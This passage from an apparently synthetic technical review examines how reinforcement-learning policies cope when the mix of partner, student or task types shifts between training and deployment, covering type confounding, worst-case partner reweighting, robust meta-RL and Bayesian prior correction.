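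A comparison with the probing version gives some idea of the training error. On the even class, a DQN that could probe scored 0.989, while one that could not scored 1.020. An optimal tutor would ignore an action that did not help, so the probing DQN must be at least 0.03 below its best possible score, apart from sampling error. The loss of 0.037 on moving from the even class to the typical one is about as large, so it could come partly from ordinary variation in training. The losses of 0.12 and 0.21 in the other direction are much harder to explain that way.

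SimEdu's students also never forget what they have learned, and its equations come from teaching experience rather than student records. The experiment shows that a change in the mix of students can lower a DQN's performance this much, but it does not show how large the drop would be in a school.

*Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) describes a tutor trained on a broader mixture of simulated students. The students vary in what they already know, and each topic has a randomly drawn difficulty threshold, which the policy has to infer from the student's answers. The policy therefore trains with students who need different teaching, but how much weight slow learners get still depends on the distributions the developer picks.

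### Type confounding

SimEdu draws its students independently of what the tutor does. When a policy learns from a log of past interactions, the actions it compares may have been tried on different kinds of people. This can bias what the policy learns even if the population never changes.

Records of 700 kidney-stone patients give a well-known example:

| | Open surgery | Closed surgery |
|---|---|---|
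| Small stones | 81 of 87 recovered (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery for kidney stones did better than closed surgery on both small and large stones, yet closed surgery did better overall because surgeons mostly used it on the easier cases. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (Xing, Gu and colleagues, 2023) points out that the same reversal can mislead agents learning to work with unfamiliar teammates. Such agents often sort teammates into broad categories, which the paper calls types, and learn one response for each. But teammates of the same type can still differ in hidden ways that affect the outcome. If the logged data pairs one response mainly with easy teammates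 and another mainly with difficult ones, the agent may learn the response that is worse for every teammate of that type.

This reversal can occur only when the mixture of teammates differs between responses, because a response that is best with every individual is best under any single mixture, however skewed. When the reversal does occur, more data of the same kind only makes the agent more confident in the wrong response. A developer who controls the simulator can avoid this by drawing teammates independently of the response being tested.

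When only the log is available, the proposed correction multiplies each outcome by

$$w=\frac{P(\text{response}\mid\text{category})}{P(\text{response}\mid\text{category},\ \text{individual})}.$$

In the surgical records, half of all patients had open surgery, but only 24% of those with small stones did. Each small-stone patient who had open surgery therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.24, or about 2.1, and each large-stone patient who had it gets a weight of about 0.65. The weighted recovery rates are 83% for open surgery and 78% for closed, so the ranking reverses. When Xing and colleagues ran Q-learning, a standard method for estimating the values of actions, on these data plus some noise, it estimated 0.77 for open surgery and 0.83 for closed. Their corrected version, CTCAT, estimated 0.84 and 0.79.

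They also built a hunting game in which two predators have to catch a prey together. The agent chose among four prepared policies, the first of which was best with every teammate. With the more difficult of the two known teammates, the first policy succeeded 40% of the time and the second 5%. With the easier one, they succeeded 96% and 88% of the time. If 90% of the first policy's records came from the difficult teammate and 90% of the second's from the easy one, the first would average 46% and the second 80%, making the worse policy look better. With a third teammate, held back for testing, the first policy succeeded 73% of the time and the second 39%.

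The researchers skewed the log of 10,000 interactions in ways like this and compared CTCAT with four established methods. Depending on the skew, the four methods came to prefer each of the inferior policies in turn, and so did CTCAT without its correction. Letting the agent watch its teammate for 15 steps instead of 5 raised the share of correct choices by about 10 percentage points for most of the four methods, but they still trailed CTCAT with its correction by about 40 points.

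The gap is large partly because the researchers designed the logs to be misleading. The correction also requires a log that identifies each individual, or at least records every relevant difference between individuals, and its weights become extreme when a response was rarely used with some individuals. It recovers the average over the population in the log, so the corrected policy can still have a mismatch loss if individuals need different responses and their proportions later change.

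### Later tests with other populations

As late as 2025, Villin and colleagues wrote that the effect of the training distribution on robustness was "under-explored" in research on unfamiliar teammates. Most later tests still introduce new partners. In *When Will You Hand It Over?* (2026), for example, a simulated humanoid robot learned to take a parcel from a partner that trained alongside it. It completed 95% and 90% of handovers with that partner in two training runs, but only 31% with scripted partners it had never encountered.

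The majority and minority settings in Melting Pot vary the ratio of trained agents to unfamiliar players within a game. In one group of scenarios, Leibo and colleagues placed one trained agent with seven unfamiliar players, four with four, or six with two. But the unfamiliar players' behaviour also changes between these scenarios, from unconditional cooperation to lasting retaliation, so the ratio alone may not explain a difference in score. Smith and colleagues used similar settings for language-model agents.

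The cleanest recent example of varying the proportions comes from supply-chain planning at Amazon. In *Ready from Day 1*, Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026) simulated products that each place their own orders and respond to a shared charge for delivery capacity. A model had to predict the total volume of deliveries. The researchers sorted the products into ten groups by demand, multiplied each group's share by its average demand raised to a power α, and rescaled the shares to add up to 1. With α = 0.2, if one group has 100 times the average demand of another, the ratio of the first group's share to the second's rises by a factor of about 2.5.

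They varied two things separately: whether training included shifted mixtures, and whether the model received a summary of the current population's composition. These are the average percentage errors at α = 0.2 in two capacity scenarios:

| Model | Trained on one mixture | Trained on shifted mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Without the composition | 29.7 and 29.6 | 23.0 and 23.2 |
| With the composition | 7.9 and 10.3 | 7.0 and 8.7 |

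Varied training helped both models, but access to the composition helped far more. Without it, a model must make the same prediction for populations that respond differently to the same charge. A third model, which forecast each product separately and added up the results, had errors of 9.0 and 8.3, close to the best. It did worse when high-demand products dominated and its small errors accumulated.

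These are forecast errors, not losses of a policy that deals with hidden types. The models could also use each product's recent history, whereas a tutor has no such history for a new student. The tutor's operator may still know roughly how many weak students the school enrols, and could give the policy that figure.

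## Training comparisons: choosing the mixture of partners

An operator who cannot predict which participants a policy will meet can still choose which ones it trains with, and how often. The obvious choice is to train with every known type equally often. Villin and colleagues tested an alternative for agents that work with unfamiliar partners, in which an adversary keeps shifting the mixture during training towards the partners the agent does badly with. The goal is a policy with the worst-case guarantee that the minimax theorem describes.

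### How the mixture shifts

Training starts with a list of partners in equal shares and a policy with random parameters. Each round then has three steps:

1. The agent plays with the partners, and the algorithm estimates its return with each one.
2. The adversary subtracts a small multiple of each return from that partner's share, then corrects the shares so that they add up to 1 and none is negative.
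3. The policy takes a small gradient step that raises its average return under the current mixture.

For a mixture p, a policy π and a step size η, the adversary's update is

$$p_{t+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\bigl[\,p_t-\eta\,J(\pi_t,\cdot)\,\bigr],$$

where J(π, ·) is the list of per-type returns and Proj picks the nearest valid set of probabilities. Suppose two partners have equal shares, the agent's returns with them are 0.8 and 0.2, and η is 0.1. Subtracting gives 0.42 and 0.48, and the correction adds 0.05 to each, so the new shares are 0.47 and 0.53. The second partner's share keeps growing until the agent does at least as well with it as with the first.

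When the agent is trained to minimize regret, the adversary instead adds to each partner's share a multiple of the agent's regret with that partner. If the best possible returns in the example are 0.9 and 0.2, the agent has a regret of 0.1 with the first partner and none with the second. The first partner's share now grows, because the agent can improve its return only with that partner.

The list also includes playing with a copy of the agent. During training, a slightly older version of the policy replaces the copy so that the partner stays fixed while the policy changes. At the end, the algorithm returns the policy from a randomly chosen round.

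Villin and colleagues compared both versions with three simpler methods. Uniform training keeps the shares equal throughout. Self-play pairs the agent only with copies of its current self, and fictitious play pairs it with randomly chosen earlier versions.

### A game small enough to calculate

In each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other 0. Villin and colleagues had the agent play three rounds with each of nine partners. Some always cooperated or always defected, while others copied the agent's last move, did the opposite, or chose at random. They could calculate returns and gradients exactly, without sampling error.

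| Training method | Average return | Lowest return | Largest regret | Average with new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case return | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 8.34 |
| Worst-case regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 7.96 |
| Uniform | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.07 |
| Fictitious play | 7.06 | 0.14 | 10.56 | 6.33 |
| Self-play | 7.25 | 0.47 | 10.19 | 6.49 |
| Random actions | 7.40 | 1.50 | 5.50 | 7.47 |

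With the training partners, each of the first three methods did best on the measure it trained for. Self-play and fictitious play scored lower on average than an agent that acted at random. Their agents had hardly learned to defect, even against partners who kept defecting.

Uniform training produced a policy close to "cooperate until the partner defects". Against a constant defector, that policy scores 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other two, for a total of 2. Defecting from the start scores 3, the most possible with this partner. Worst-case training therefore scores 1 point more than uniform training with the constant defector, but 0.85 points less on the uniform average. It has the higher average score only if constant defectors make up more than about half of the mixture.

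The worst-case policy never learns to cooperate, partly because its objective rules out cooperation in the first round. The agent can be sure of earning 3 from a constant defector only if it defects before it knows anything about its partner. Two copies of this agent defect against each other in every round and earn 3 each, while two cooperators would earn 12 each. The difference is the regret of 9 in the table. Any policy that always defects against a constant defector also always defects against its own copy, so no policy in this game can keep the same minimum payoff with a lower maximum regret, although Villin and colleagues suggest that another policy could.

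Once the adversary has moved the whole mixture to the constant defector, cooperative partners no longer appear in training. The agent therefore never learns how to respond to them, even though the objective leaves it free to cooperate with a partner who has already cooperated. Training to minimize regret avoids this because always defecting causes no regret with a constant defector but a great deal with a copy of the agent. The adversary therefore brings back the situations where cooperation increases the agent's return.

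The last column of the table shows results with 512 new partners that behaved similarly to the original nine. The worst-case policy has a higher average here than the uniform one, but most of its improvement over its training average comes from a change in how the average is weighted, rather than from better generalisation. The worst-case policy earns only 3 when it plays with a copy of itself, and that pairing counts for a tenth of the training average but at most 1/513 of the test average. Without it, the policy's training average would have been 8.21.

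### The cooking task

Villin and colleagues then used a two-player version of Overcooked, a soup-making game. Each agent sees only the area around it, and every soup delivered earns both agents 20 points.

To get partners with different habits, they trained ten policies in separate small groups. Each policy was trained on its own reward plus its partner's reward multiplied by a random weight between −0.2 and 1.2. Some policies therefore gained slightly when their partner's reward fell, while for others the partner's reward counted more than their own. The weight on penalties also varied between policies. Ten more policies, trained the same way from a different random seed, served as the new partners.

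The agents had recurrent memory and trained with PPO for 40 million steps, with three seeds in each of two kitchen layouts. In the two worst-case methods, 5% of episodes used a randomly chosen partner, which kept the estimates for every partner up to date. The scores are averages over both layouts:

| Training method | Training partners: average | Training partners: lowest | New partners: average | New partners: lowest |
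|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case return | 266.9 | 225.3 | 195.7 | 66.0 |
| Worst-case regret | 232.0 | 144.3 | 172.2 | 65.1 |
| Uniform | 209.7 | 96.8 | 151.4 | 33.6 |
| Fictitious play | 129.9 | 0.2 | 152.2 | 16.7 |
| Self-play | 124.8 | 15.7 | 117.4 | 6.7 |

A policy's lowest return with any one training partner is also its return under the worst mixture of those partners, so the scores with each partner show how much reweighting can lower its average return. Moving from equal shares to another mixture can lower the uniformly trained agent's average by up to 113 points, compared with at most 42 for the agent trained for worst-case return. The worst-case agent's lowest score is also higher than the uniformly trained agent's average under equal shares.

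With new partners, the lowest score of the agent trained for worst-case return falls from 225 to 66, because its guarantee covers only partners on the training list. This agent still has the highest average score, but with three seeds the size of its lead is uncertain. The standard errors of the averages are 6 points for this agent, 15 for the agent trained for worst-case regret and 20 for the uniformly trained agent. The agents trained for worst-case return and worst-case regret have nearly the same lowest score, about twice that of the uniformly trained agent.

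The agent trained with fictitious play scores 80 points less than the uniformly trained agent when paired with the training partners, but matches it when paired with new ones. Much of what the uniformly trained agent learned therefore seems specific to the ten partners it trained with.

### Why worst-case training won on the uniform average

Uniform training optimizes the uniform average, so the best policy it could find would score at least as high on that measure as any other. Here it scored 57 points less than worst-case training, so its policy was at least 57 points below the best possible.

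Villin and colleagues suggest that the shifting mixture works like a curriculum, leading the agent to explore more and learn faster. In one layout, the uniformly trained agent still scored close to zero with at least one partner. An agent that almost never delivers a soup with some partner has few rewarded episodes to learn from. The adversary gives that partner a larger share of the mixture, so the agent has more chances to succeed for the first time. The share can shrink once the agent improves.

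No control experiment separates this effect from the benefit of preparing for the worst mixture. One possible control is to train the uniform agent for longer. If it caught up, the adversary's main contribution would be faster training. Another control is to shift the mixture on a schedule that doesn't depend on the agent's scores.

The regret version may have done worse because its estimates of the best possible returns were poor. Villin and colleagues used 10 million steps to train the reference policy for each partner. For ten partners, the total is more than twice the number of steps in the agent's own training, and they still consider the resulting estimates too approximate.

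A milder method samples difficult partners more often without letting an adversary choose the mixture. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) describes this as a smooth approximation to worst-case training. Its experiments used uniform sampling so that the choice of which partners to emphasise would not affect the comparison between methods.

### Hidden layouts in Battleship

In Battleship, the hidden type is the layout of the ships. The agent fires at one square at a time and learns only whether it hit or sank something. Ahuja (2026), in *Adversarial Latent-State Training for Robust Policies in Partially Observable Domains*, trained agents on layouts from different samplers and counted the shots they needed to sink every ship. One sampler placed ships uniformly at random and another tended to spread them out. The move from uniform to spread-out layouts is close to pure reweighting, since the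 rules stay the same and only the frequencies of layouts change. These are averages over three seeds, with lower numbers better:

| Training layouts | Shots on uniform layouts | Shots on spread-out layouts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform only | 90.0 | 100.3 | 10.3 |
| Fixed mixture of samplers | 91.3 | 94.5 | 3.1 |
| Alternating uniform and spread-out | 93.3 | 84.4 | −8.9 |

Ahuja emphasises the smaller differences in the lower rows. But each difference is a raw drop, and for the uniform-only agent it understates the mismatch loss. On spread-out layouts, the agent from alternating training needs about 16 fewer shots than the uniform-only agent, so the uniform-only agent's mismatch loss is at least about 16 shots.

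Policies trained by alternating need 3.3 extra shots on uniform layouts, which is not much more than the variation between seeds. If the averages are accurate, alternating training is the better choice once more than about 17% of layouts come from the spread-out sampler. The fixed mixture, which Ahuja considers the most balanced option, is not the best choice at any proportion of spread-out layouts.

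All these agents play badly. On a standard board, with 17 ship squares out of 100, random firing takes about 95 shots on average. Ahuja acknowledges that scripted players do much better than the trained agents. The figure of 100.3 must also be wrong, because the same results give 100.0 as the average for the worst tenth of games. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in a competent agent.

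Ahuja also replaced the prepared samplers with an adversary that learned to choose layouts. The adversary trained for 50,000 steps in each of three generations, compared with a million for the agent. Over three seeds, this gave nine generations, and in four of them the adversary's layouts were easier for the agent than uniformly sampled ones. Ahuja attributes this to too little training, but the evidence is thin. A test with four times as many steps changed the adversary's effect from −1.4 shots to +0.1, but it covered only one generation. Worst-case training depends on an adversary that can find the agent's weaknesses, and these are easier to find when choosing from ten partners than from a vast number of layouts.

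One of Ahuja's proofs is relevant to how operators describe a mixture. Suppose a type consists of two yes-or-no attributes, and a policy sees the first and guesses that the second is the same. The policy is always right in a population where the attributes always match and always wrong in one where they always differ. Each attribute can still be present in exactly half of each population, so an operator who tracks the frequency of each attribute separately would miss a change from one population to the other.

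### Limiting the adversary

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, worst-case training reduced performance because the adversary could choose a mixture made up entirely of partners that always defect. Limiting the adversary to plausible mixtures, as Androulakis and Dimitrakakis suggested, can reduce this loss. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (Aggarwal and How, 2026) does this for games in which one team knows a hidden fact, such as the location of a flag, and the other team does not.

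The worked example has three types, with expected shares of 25%, 70% and 5%. The adversary can choose any mixture in which the rare type makes up at most 15%. Within this range, the policy trained for worst-case return has a lowest return of 0.627, compared with 0.435 for the policy trained for worst-case regret. Averaged over randomly chosen mixtures in the range, the regret-trained policy does better, with a return of 0.735 compared with 0.696. Close to the expected shares, a policy designed only for those shares still does better than the regret-trained one.

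Without the 15% limit, minimising the largest regret gives much worse results in the plausible range. In 39% of its choices, the policy then takes an action that suits only the rare type, and it has the lowest average and minimum returns of all the methods compared. The average return an operator gives up for robustness therefore depends heavily on which mixtures the adversary may use.

### Which partners to include

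A developer chooses which partners to include in training as well as their shares. *Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) gives a simple example of how performance can fall against a partner that was left out. Two agents learn by playing each other in a game where they compete to claim squares on a grid. One agent's win rate against an opponent that moved at random fell from 73.5% after 8,000 episodes to 21.6% after 12,000. The win rate between the two learning agents stayed near 50% throughout because each kept adapting to the other, so the training scores did not reveal the decline.

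Singh then replaced the learning opponent with the random one in 20% of episodes, a technique called opponent mixing. After 12,000 episodes, the win rate against the random opponent averaged 77.1% over ten seeds, ranging from 56% to 94%. Facing the random opponent in 20% of training episodes was thus enough for fairly good results when it became the only opponent. But the collapse comes from a single run, and Singh tested against the same opponent that had been mixed in, so it remains unknown whether mixing also helps against other unfamiliar opponents.

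Training should also include partners who adapt to the agent. In *NestRL* (2026), every method tested succeeded more often with unfamiliar adaptive partners after training with adaptive ones. Developers can also generate new partners during training. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) alternates between improving the agent and creating teammates that expose its weaknesses. The resulting agents did substantially better with unseen teammates than agents trained by earlier methods, both in Overcooked and in a food-gathering game.

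An adversary that can create partners can easily lower the score in a cooperative game by creating ones that sabotage it. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, found that some adversarially trained partners in a cooking game blocked the plate dispenser by standing in front of it. An agent learns nothing useful from such a partner, since no way of playing would score well with it.

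One solution is to allow only partners whose behaviour would be the best response to some player. Each adversarial partner trains to score as well as it can with a helper called a manipulator. The manipulator adjusts its play so that the habits the partner learns will fail with the agent under test. In one kitchen, an agent that scored 240 with a copy of itself scored 4.6 with a partner found this way. The agent played as if both cooks would circle the kitchen clockwise, but the partner went the other way, and each waited for the other to move.

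This method itself introduces a change of partner, because the adversarial partner trains with the manipulator and then plays with the agent. It may therefore fail merely because the agent is unfamiliar. To prevent this, Lauffer and colleagues add games with the agent to the partner's training, which they call partner-play regularisation. A weight of 10–20% on these games worked best for training robust agents. With too much weight, the manipulator loses its influence over what the partner learns.

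The resulting agents played a game where two players score by collecting coins of the same colour. An agent trained against an unrestricted adversary scored zero, because the adversary never collected a coin. Under one kind of attack, an agent trained against a restricted adversary scored 0.72, compared with 0.16 for a self-play agent. Under a second kind, the scores were 0.88 and 0.96 respectively.

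## Training comparisons: adapting after deployment

Worst-case training prepares a policy for new mixtures before deployment. Once deployed, a policy can also use its interactions with participants to infer the current participant's type within an episode and to learn, across episodes, how common each type has become.

The seller who posts a price of 2 could learn the new mixture by counting sales. In training, about 60 of every 100 buyers accepted that price. If only 30 of the next 100 accept, the share of low buyers has probably risen to about 70%, and the seller should switch to 1. But a policy that clears its memory at the end of each episode cannot count across buyers, so it treats the thousandth buyer like the first.

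### Learning to adapt

Meta-reinforcement learning trains a policy on many tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from its own experience. *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual assumption that the training tasks and the test task are drawn from the same distribution. In the Bayesian version, the goal is to find the policy with the highest average return under that distribution. If the hidden task is a participant's type, the distribution is the mix of types in training.

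A policy trained this way can adapt to each participant, but its inferences can still reflect the old mix of types because its belief about each participant starts from the training proportions. For models that learn from their recent history, *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) equates the prior with the training distribution and treats a mismatch at deployment as a separate source of bias.

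The training mixture also affects which evidence the policy collects. A robot trained on goals near its starting point learns to search nearby. If most goals are farther away after deployment, it may never find one, and its memory will then contain no examples of where the goals are.

### A set of policies for larger and larger shifts

*Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Ajay, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) handles changes in the task mix by training several policies instead of one. Its method, DiAMetR, trains the first policy on the ordinary training mixture and each later one for a larger shift from that mixture. After deployment, a bandit algorithm tries the policies on new tasks and learns which one earns the most reward.

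For shifts among n equally common training tasks, each policy solves

$$\max_\pi\min_q\sum_{i=1}^n q_i\,J(\pi,i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^n\frac1n\log\frac{1}{n\,q_i}\le\varepsilon.$$

An adversary chooses the task shares q to minimize the policy's return, and ε limits how far the shares may move from 1/n. At ε = 0, every share stays at 1/n. The limit also keeps every task in training, because the sum it bounds becomes infinite when a share reaches zero. With two tasks and ε = 0.5, each share is at least 10%. The limit therefore avoids the problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, where the adversary removed every cooperative partner from training.

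Ajay and colleagues say they aim to minimise the largest regret, but their objective maximises the lowest return. The adversary may therefore choose a distant goal merely because any robot takes longer to reach it.

### Too little or too much robustness

Ajay and colleagues also analysed a search problem to show what happens when a policy prepares for the wrong size of shift. A robot checks one place per episode until it finds a goal hidden in one of many places. If it checks a place with probability π, it needs 1/π episodes on average to find a goal there. The best search rule makes these probabilities proportional to the square root of each place's chance of holding the goal, so the robot checks a place twice as often if it is four times as likely to hold the goal.

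Let N₀ places be familiar from training and N₁ be unfamiliar. If a share a of goals is now in unfamiliar places, but the policy prepared for a share b, its extra search time is

$$\Bigl(c+\frac1c-2\Bigr)\sqrt{a(1-a)N_0N_1},\qquad c=\sqrt{\frac{a(1-b)}{b(1-a)}}.$$

The extra time is zero when a = b and grows as b moves away from a in either direction. With 10 familiar and 90 unfamiliar places, and 1% of training goals in the unfamiliar ones, the formula gives these average search times:

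| Unfamiliar share the policy prepared for | Episodes if the share stays at 1% | Episodes if it rises to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (no robustness) | 17 | 107 |
| 12.5% | 23 | 58 |
| 25% | 28 | 56 |
| 90% (every place equally likely) | 100 | 100 |

A policy prepared for everything does nearly as badly after this shift as an unprepared one, and far worse than the unprepared one if no shift occurs. A rough guess at the new share is good enough, because the policy prepared for half the true share needs only two more episodes than the best one. A small set of policies can therefore cover a wide range of shifts, although this calculation leaves out the episodes that the bandit spends choosing among them.

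### Four robot tasks

The experiments used four simulated tasks. A four-legged robot had to walk to a hidden target, a simpler robot had to reach a fixed target in unknown wind, and a robot arm had to find an object in one task and push a block to a hidden target in another. In all four, the robot earned a reward only on reaching the target. Each trial lasted one episode in the wind task. In the others it lasted two, so the robot could use what it found in the first episode to guide the second.

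Some of the tests were close to pure reweighting. For the four-legged robot, training distances followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2. In the most extreme test, every target was between 0.65 and 0.7 away, a range containing about 0.9% of training targets. Other tests used targets or winds outside the training range, and for these DiAMetR trained on imagined tasks from a generative model.

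DiAMetR's bandit had 250 trials to choose a policy, and Ajay and colleagues gave three other meta-reinforcement learning methods, including VariBAD, the same number for further training. DiAMetR did at least as well as the other methods on the training mixture and better on the shifted ones, and its lead grew as the shift got larger. The extra training hardly changed the other methods' performance, which is unsurprising because their original training had taken 37,500 trials. Choosing among trained policies needs much less data than changing one, but it requires training the whole set beforehand.

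The bandit's choice also outperformed a policy with a fixed, medium level of robustness, except in a version of the walking task that rewarded the robot continuously for getting closer to the target. There the medium policy did about as well, perhaps because the robot no longer had to find the target by chance before it could learn anything. A policy with a fixed, high level of robustness did poorly when the shift was small.

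The results apply to buyers or students only by analogy, because goals and wind are not participants. A target does not conceal its position or respond to earlier treatment. Poor trials also matter more with people. For a tutor, 250 trials would mean 250 students, some of whom would get a policy that suits the new class badly. The bandit also needs the mixture to stay fixed while it chooses, which Ajay and colleagues assume.

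### Inference without the training mixture

Another approach tries to infer the task without relying on the training distribution. Ma, Zhong and Wang (2025), in *Behavior-agnostic Task Inference for Robust Offline In-context Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when agents are trained on logs to adapt from context, most learn an approximate form of Bayesian inference based on the training distribution. Their method, BATI, instead models how the environment responds to actions and chooses the task that makes the observed responses most likely.

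Some adaptation methods mainly address changes in how the agent gathers its evidence. In a tutoring log, for example, teachers may have given hints mostly to weak students. A network trained on that log can learn to treat hints as a sign of weakness. If the deployed tutor gives everyone hints, the network will then mistake strong students for weak ones. A method like BATI would use only students' responses to the hints. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the same problem by training a representation that suppresses traces of the policy that collected the data.

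BATI outperformed other methods on simulated robots, even with considerable noise. But these tests involved unfamiliar evidence about the task and did not isolate a change in the weights of known types, so they don't show how much BATI would help after such a change.

Choosing the type that best explains the evidence also means treating all types as equally common. When types differ in frequency and the evidence is weak, this method can pick a rare type even though a common one is more probable.

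### Unfamiliar partners in a cooking game

*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sequence models can adapt to a partner using the record of their earlier games together. The tests used a version of Overcooked in which each cook sees only a small area and the recipe changes.

One method, algorithm distillation, records an agent's games while the agent learns to play with a partner, then trains a model to predict the agent's next action from that record. The model is meant to improve with a new partner as the original agent did. A second method trains a model to predict an expert's action from a sample of play with the partner. A third uses the same data but trains the model to maximise return.

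The training data came from games with 80 partners that had themselves learned by reinforcement. The test partners were scripted and came from four other families, so the test changed the types, not just their weights. A second test changed the kitchens as well. These are the average scores:

| Method | New partners, familiar kitchens | New partners, new kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm distillation | 8.1 | 2.6 |
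| Predicting expert actions | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| Maximising return | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| Random actions | 7.4 | 8.0 |

Scores varied widely between partners, which the averages don't show. One family of scripted partners can cook and deliver soup alone. With these partners, an agent acting at random scored between 35 and 40 in four of the six familiar kitchens, and the first two trained models scored 40. With the least independent family, in the hardest kitchen, algorithm distillation and the expert-action model got in the way, scoring −18.0 and −23.4, while the random agent scored 0.

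Scores also stayed flat over 100 episodes with the same partner. They were somewhat higher with held-out partners of the kind used in training but still showed no strong improvement over time, so the severity of the shift does not fully explain the lack of improvement.

The training data may partly explain this. Each record comes from one of 1,024 parallel games that trained the agent together, so it leaves out most of the experience that improved the agent. The standard model also processes only 500 steps at a time, or five of the 146 recorded episodes. Jing and colleagues extended this to as many as 10,000 steps, and the longer history helped in some settings but was not enough in the hardest ones.

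### Learning a pattern across tasks

*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) tests adaptation across episodes more directly, using text games. An agent plays ten games in a row that share a hidden pattern. In the number-guessing game, the prompt gives a range of 1 to 1,000, but all ten numbers may come from the same set of three. Each number acts as a type, and the agent has to learn the mixture that produces it.

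GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, three commercial models since replaced by newer ones, often failed to use such patterns. In one run, the previous nine numbers lay between 1,461 and 2,278. Gemini included this range in its output, but its first guess in the tenth game was 5,365.

Mittal and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, in two ways. One version trained on single games, and the other on sequences of ten, with the total score as its reward. They tested both on familiar patterns and on a held-out pattern in each game. Here are the total scores for three of the six games, out of a possible 10 or slightly less:

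| Game and pattern | Trained on sequences | Trained on single games | No further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing, familiar | 5.78 | 3.36 | 2.23 |
| Number guessing, held out | 6.11 | 4.03 | 2.82 |
| Wordle, familiar | 6.23 | 3.26 | 2.54 |
| Wordle, held out | 5.07 | 3.07 | 2.13 |
| Secretary, familiar | 7.60 | 7.07 | 4.58 |
| Secretary, held out | 4.31 | 4.43 | 4.33 |

On familiar number-guessing patterns, both trained versions earned about 0.35 in the first game. By the tenth, one version earned 0.31, but the version trained on sequences earned 0.63, so it had learned to improve with experience. Neither played well, though. Plain binary search never needs more than 14 guesses in these games, which guarantees a total of at least 7.2 without any memory of earlier games.

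A swap experiment tested gathering evidence and using it separately. One version played the first few number games, then the other took over with the full record. The sequence-trained version raised the score in the remaining games by 1–17% when it replaced the player that gathered the evidence, and by 13–30% when it replaced the player that used it.

In the secretary game, the agent sees 20 candidates' scores one at a time and must accept or reject each candidate before seeing the next. In the familiar patterns, the best candidate came first, came second, or was the only one with a score above 0.6. In the held-out pattern, scores always rose, so waiting for the last candidate would have earned the full 10 points. Every version of the agent earned less than half of that.

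The held-out tests used new kinds of patterns rather than changing the frequencies of known ones. In another test, the model trained on three games and played a fourth, so the task changed too. It scored 14% higher on average than the model without further training.

Models that were shown the correct answer after every training game lost about 0.5 points when the feedback in deployment showed only whether they had succeeded, while models trained with this sparser feedback maintained their performance. A deployed policy rarely receives a participant's true type, so training that reveals it after each episode may teach the policy to adapt in a way that fails in deployment.

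### Replacing the old mixture

If a policy keeps an explicit belief about types, its operator can correct the assumed mix without retraining. For example, an assistant might train with partners who are 90% skilled and 10% novices. Novices fumble the first step 80% of the time, and skilled partners 20%. After the first step, the assistant chooses whether to lead or follow. It earns 1 for leading a novice or following a skilled partner, and 0 otherwise.

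After deployment, 124 of the first 200 partners fumble, or 62%. If x is the new share of novices,

$$0.8x+0.2(1-x)=0.62,$$

so x = 0.7. To correct the belief, the operator multiplies the probability of each type by its new share divided by its old share, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta)\propto b_{\text{old}}(\theta)\,\frac{q(\theta)}{p(\theta)}.$$

| First step | Probability of a novice, old mixture | Probability of a novice, new mixture |
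|---|---|---|
| Fumbled | 31% | 90% |
| Done correctly | 3% | 37% |

With the old mixture, the assistant always follows, because its estimated probability of a novice never exceeds 50%. It now earns 0.3 per episode. With the corrected belief, it leads after a fumble and follows otherwise, which earns 0.8. No policy can do better with this evidence, so the correction removes the entire mismatch loss of 0.5.

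Averaging the assistant's old beliefs over the 200 episodes once gives an estimate of only 20% novices, because each belief still leans towards the training mixture. Using 20% as the new starting belief and averaging again gives 33%, and further rounds approach 70%.

The estimate of 70% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. A moderate error does no harm in this example, because the same rule is best whenever novices make up between 20% and 80% of partners. Where precision matters more, the operator can allow for the uncertainty. *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (2025) estimates a shared prior from earlier tasks and, in one version, widens it to guard against estimation error. In a simulated recommendation task, its algorithms performed nearly as well as one given the true prior.

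### When the correction fails

The correction needs evidence that separates the types. If novices fumbled 55% of the time and skilled partners 45%, the standard error of the estimated novice share would be about 35 percentage points after 200 episodes, and reducing it to 6 would take about 7,600 episodes. The policy's own actions can also hide the difference between types. For example, if a seller posts a price that every buyer accepts, the seller has to try a higher price on some buyers to learn anything about the mixture.

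It also assumes that each type still behaves as it did in training. If 180 of the 200 partners had fumbled, the equation would give a novice share of 117%, which would show that something else had changed. But a smaller change can go unnoticed. For example, confusing new controls might make skilled partners fumble more often, and the operator would wrongly conclude that novices had become more common.

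Many networks have no separate belief to correct when the mix of types changes. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts recurrent policies, which infer the task implicitly in their memory, with VariBAD, which represents its belief about the task explicitly. In a recurrent policy, the old mixture can affect both the memory and the layers that turn memory into actions, so there may be no single number to replace.

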